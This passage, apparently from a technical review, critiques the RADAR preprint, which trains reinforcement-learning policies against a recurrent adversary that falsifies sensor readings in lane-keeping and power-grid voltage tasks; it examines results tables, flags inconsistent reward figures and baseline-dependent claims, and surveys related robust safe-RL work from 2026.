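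The adversary is a recurrent network with 128 hidden units. At each step it receives the true state, the agent's last action and its own last perturbation, and it outputs the centre of a normal distribution. The algorithm draws a perturbation from this distribution and clips it to the physical limits. Training repeats three steps:

1. PPO updates the adversary twice, with the reward $-r_t+0.5\,c_t$.
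2. PPO updates the policy, with the reward $r_t-\lambda c_t$.
3. The multiplier changes according to $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\lambda+0.01(J_c-d)\big)$, where $J_c$ is the cost measured in the collected episodes.

Amiri chose two adversary updates per policy update because five made the adversary overfit to the current policy and destabilized training. The preprint mistakenly writes the problem as a maximum over $\lambda$, which would give a policy below its cost limit an infinite value. The update in step 3 correctly lowers $\lambda$ for such a policy.

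RADAR's adversary can remember its last perturbation but doesn't have to stay close to it. In the lane-keeping task, it can add 0.1 radians to the steering angle at one step and subtract 0.1 at the next. The set of allowed perturbations is therefore uncoupled, and perturbations are linked over time only if the adversary learns to link them. By the argument given earlier, memory can't make the best attack on the finished policy more harmful, because that policy has no memory and the adversary sees the true state. Memory may still help the adversary find a harmful attack during training.

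With a single adversary, RADAR also computes only one of its two worst cases. It measures cost under an adversary that attacks both reward and cost, and that adversary may not cause the highest cost, as in the earlier example with a fast and a slow driving policy.

### RADAR's tests

The lane-keeping task has a cost limit of 10 steps outside the lane per 200-step episode. In the second task, the agent controls a simulated power grid with 14 connection points, called buses. It sets the voltage of six generators in five-minute steps over 24 hours. Each bus adds 1 to the cost at every step when its voltage is more than 6% from nominal, and the cost limit is 50. The adversary can falsify each voltage reading by up to 5%.

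Amiri trained five copies of each method, then trained a new adversary from scratch against each finished policy, which is good practice. The table gives results under these adversaries for RADAR and three of its seven baselines. An episode counts as a violation if its total cost exceeds the limit.

| Method | Lane-keeping: episodes over the limit | Lane-keeping: unsafe steps | Voltage: episodes over the limit | Voltage: unsafe steps |
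|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' model of false readings | 47% | 8.9% | 58% | 10.1% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62% | 11.4% | 71% | 13.2% |
| Constrained training, per-step attacks | 33% | 5.8% | 42% | 6.9% |
| RADAR | 24% | 4.2% | 31% | 5.6% |

The other baselines had more violations in the lane-keeping task. A version of Pinto and colleagues' method with the same recurrent adversary but no cost constraint exceeded the cost limit in 58% of episodes. A safe method trained without an adversary exceeded it in fewer than 10% of episodes without attacks and in more than 70% under attack. If these results hold up, the agent needed both the cost constraint and training under attack to keep violations low.

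In lane-keeping, RADAR averaged 8.4 unsafe steps per episode, within the limit of 10, but about a quarter of its episodes exceeded that limit. The preprint defines this share of episodes inconsistently, in one place as those over the limit and in another as those with any violation. It also says the policy stays in its lane even under the worst attack, which may be true of the single trajectory it shows but contradicts the table.

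Both headline claims, 35% higher worst-case reward and over 80% fewer violations, depend on the choice of baseline. In lane-keeping, RADAR's worst-case reward was 221.7, compared with 164.2 for the version of Pinto and colleagues' method. Constrained training with per-step attacks, the baseline most like RADAR, scored 207.8, so RADAR's reward was 7% higher. In the voltage task, 5.6% of RADAR's steps were unsafe, compared with 28.3% for Pinto and colleagues' method. RADAR had 19% fewer unsafe steps than constrained training in that task and 28% fewer in lane-keeping.

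The reported rewards can't come from the stated reward functions. In lane-keeping, the reward is minus the squared distance from the centre, so no episode can have a positive total, yet ordinary training scored 245.3 without an attack. In the voltage task, the reward is minus a squared deviation, yet ordinary training scored 189.6. The rewards may include an unstated bonus for each step, but readers can't check the figures without knowing it. The preprint also gives RADAR's worst-case reward as 1.8 times that of Pinto and colleagues' method at the largest budget. It lists the scores only for a budget of 0.1, where the ratio is 1.35.

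"Worst-case reward" here means the lowest total reward among 100 episodes under the newly trained adversary. Amiri calls it a lower bound on the true worst case, but a stronger adversary could reduce the expected reward further. The result also depends on chance and on the number of episodes, since the minimum would usually be lower over 1,000 episodes than over 100.

### The evidence that the recurrent adversary helps

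Amiri varied the number of steps over which the test perturbations stayed correlated. With independent perturbations, all methods did about equally well. As the correlation lengthened to 10, 20 and 50 steps, RADAR's lead over training with per-step attacks grew. At 50 steps, training with per-step attacks led to 63% more safety violations than RADAR. This agrees with the earlier sensor example, but it doesn't show that an uncoupled budget is too narrow, since that budget also allows steady errors.

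The clearest test would replace RADAR's recurrent adversary with a per-step gradient attack and change nothing else. Amiri trained such a variant, but the passage on this experiment repeats the comparison with Pinto and colleagues' method instead of giving the variant's scores. In the discussion, Amiri reports that the variant had 41% more violations than RADAR when the correlation lasted longer than ten steps. The constrained baseline also lacks a recurrent adversary, but it defines the safety cost differently, so its results can't isolate the effect of the recurrent adversary.

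Amiri believes that the recurrent adversary taught the policy to recognise slow drifts and compensate for them. The policy can't do this in lane-keeping, because it has no memory and receives only the car's current position, heading and speed, so it can't distinguish a drift in the steering from an ordinary deviation. It may have learned to stay further from the lane boundary, which would help against any perturbation.

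The two tasks also avoid the hardest case for a single adversary, in which lowering reward conflicts with raising cost. Pushing the car away from the centre lowers its reward and eventually raises its cost, as does pushing a voltage away from nominal, so RADAR's adversary seldom has to choose between the two aims. In the run tasks on which Xu and colleagues tested TCRL, higher speed earns more reward but can also break the speed limit, so an adversary that mainly lowers reward may miss the attacks that raise cost the most.

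Amiri acknowledges that RADAR has no formal safety guarantee and, where human lives are at stake, recommends adding a separate verification step or a safety shield that blocks unsafe actions. Amiri also notes that RADAR needs an accurate simulator, hasn't been tested on physical hardware, and uses an adversary with access to the policy's parameters. That assumption may be too pessimistic for some uses, and attacks by adversaries with less access weren't tested. Training took 22.4 hours, compared with 12.3 for ordinary PPO and 21.0 for the constrained baseline. The trained policy runs as fast as an ordinary one because it doesn't include the adversary.

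### Related work later in 2026

Other work from 2026 combines safety limits with an adversary or with changing dynamics, but is not presented as a defence against coupled perturbations. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (April 2026) treats outside disturbances as the choices of an adversarial policy that helps determine the next state. The agent must meet its safety constraint against every such policy. The proposed algorithm, RHC-UCRL, learns a model of the system and has guarantees on violations and on regret, the reward lost while learning. Neither TCRL nor RADAR offers such guarantees. The paper stresses that an adversary can aim to break the constraint instead of only lowering reward, and claims to be the first to study safety constraints in this setting. That claim is true only in a narrow sense, because Li and colleagues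 had already trained against a separate adversary for safety in 2023, though their method placed a requirement on every state instead of a limit on total cost.

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) limits the highest cost reached during an episode instead of the total. For the lane-keeping car, such a limit could cap how far it strays from the centre, which a count of unsafe steps can't do. The method was trained on the simulated robot HalfCheetah under perturbed dynamics, with a perturbation parameter of $\sigma=2.0$. When tested at $\sigma=1.5$, it kept its peak cost below the limit and earned more reward than the three baselines. If $\sigma$ measures the size of the perturbation, the test was milder than the training, so the result is little evidence of how the method handles stronger disturbances.

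No independent replication of TCRL or RADAR appears to have come out by early October 2026. Xu and colleagues link to a public repository that they say contains a detailed version of the paper and more implementation details. Amiri's preprint gives an anonymised link to its code in one place and an unfilled placeholder in another.
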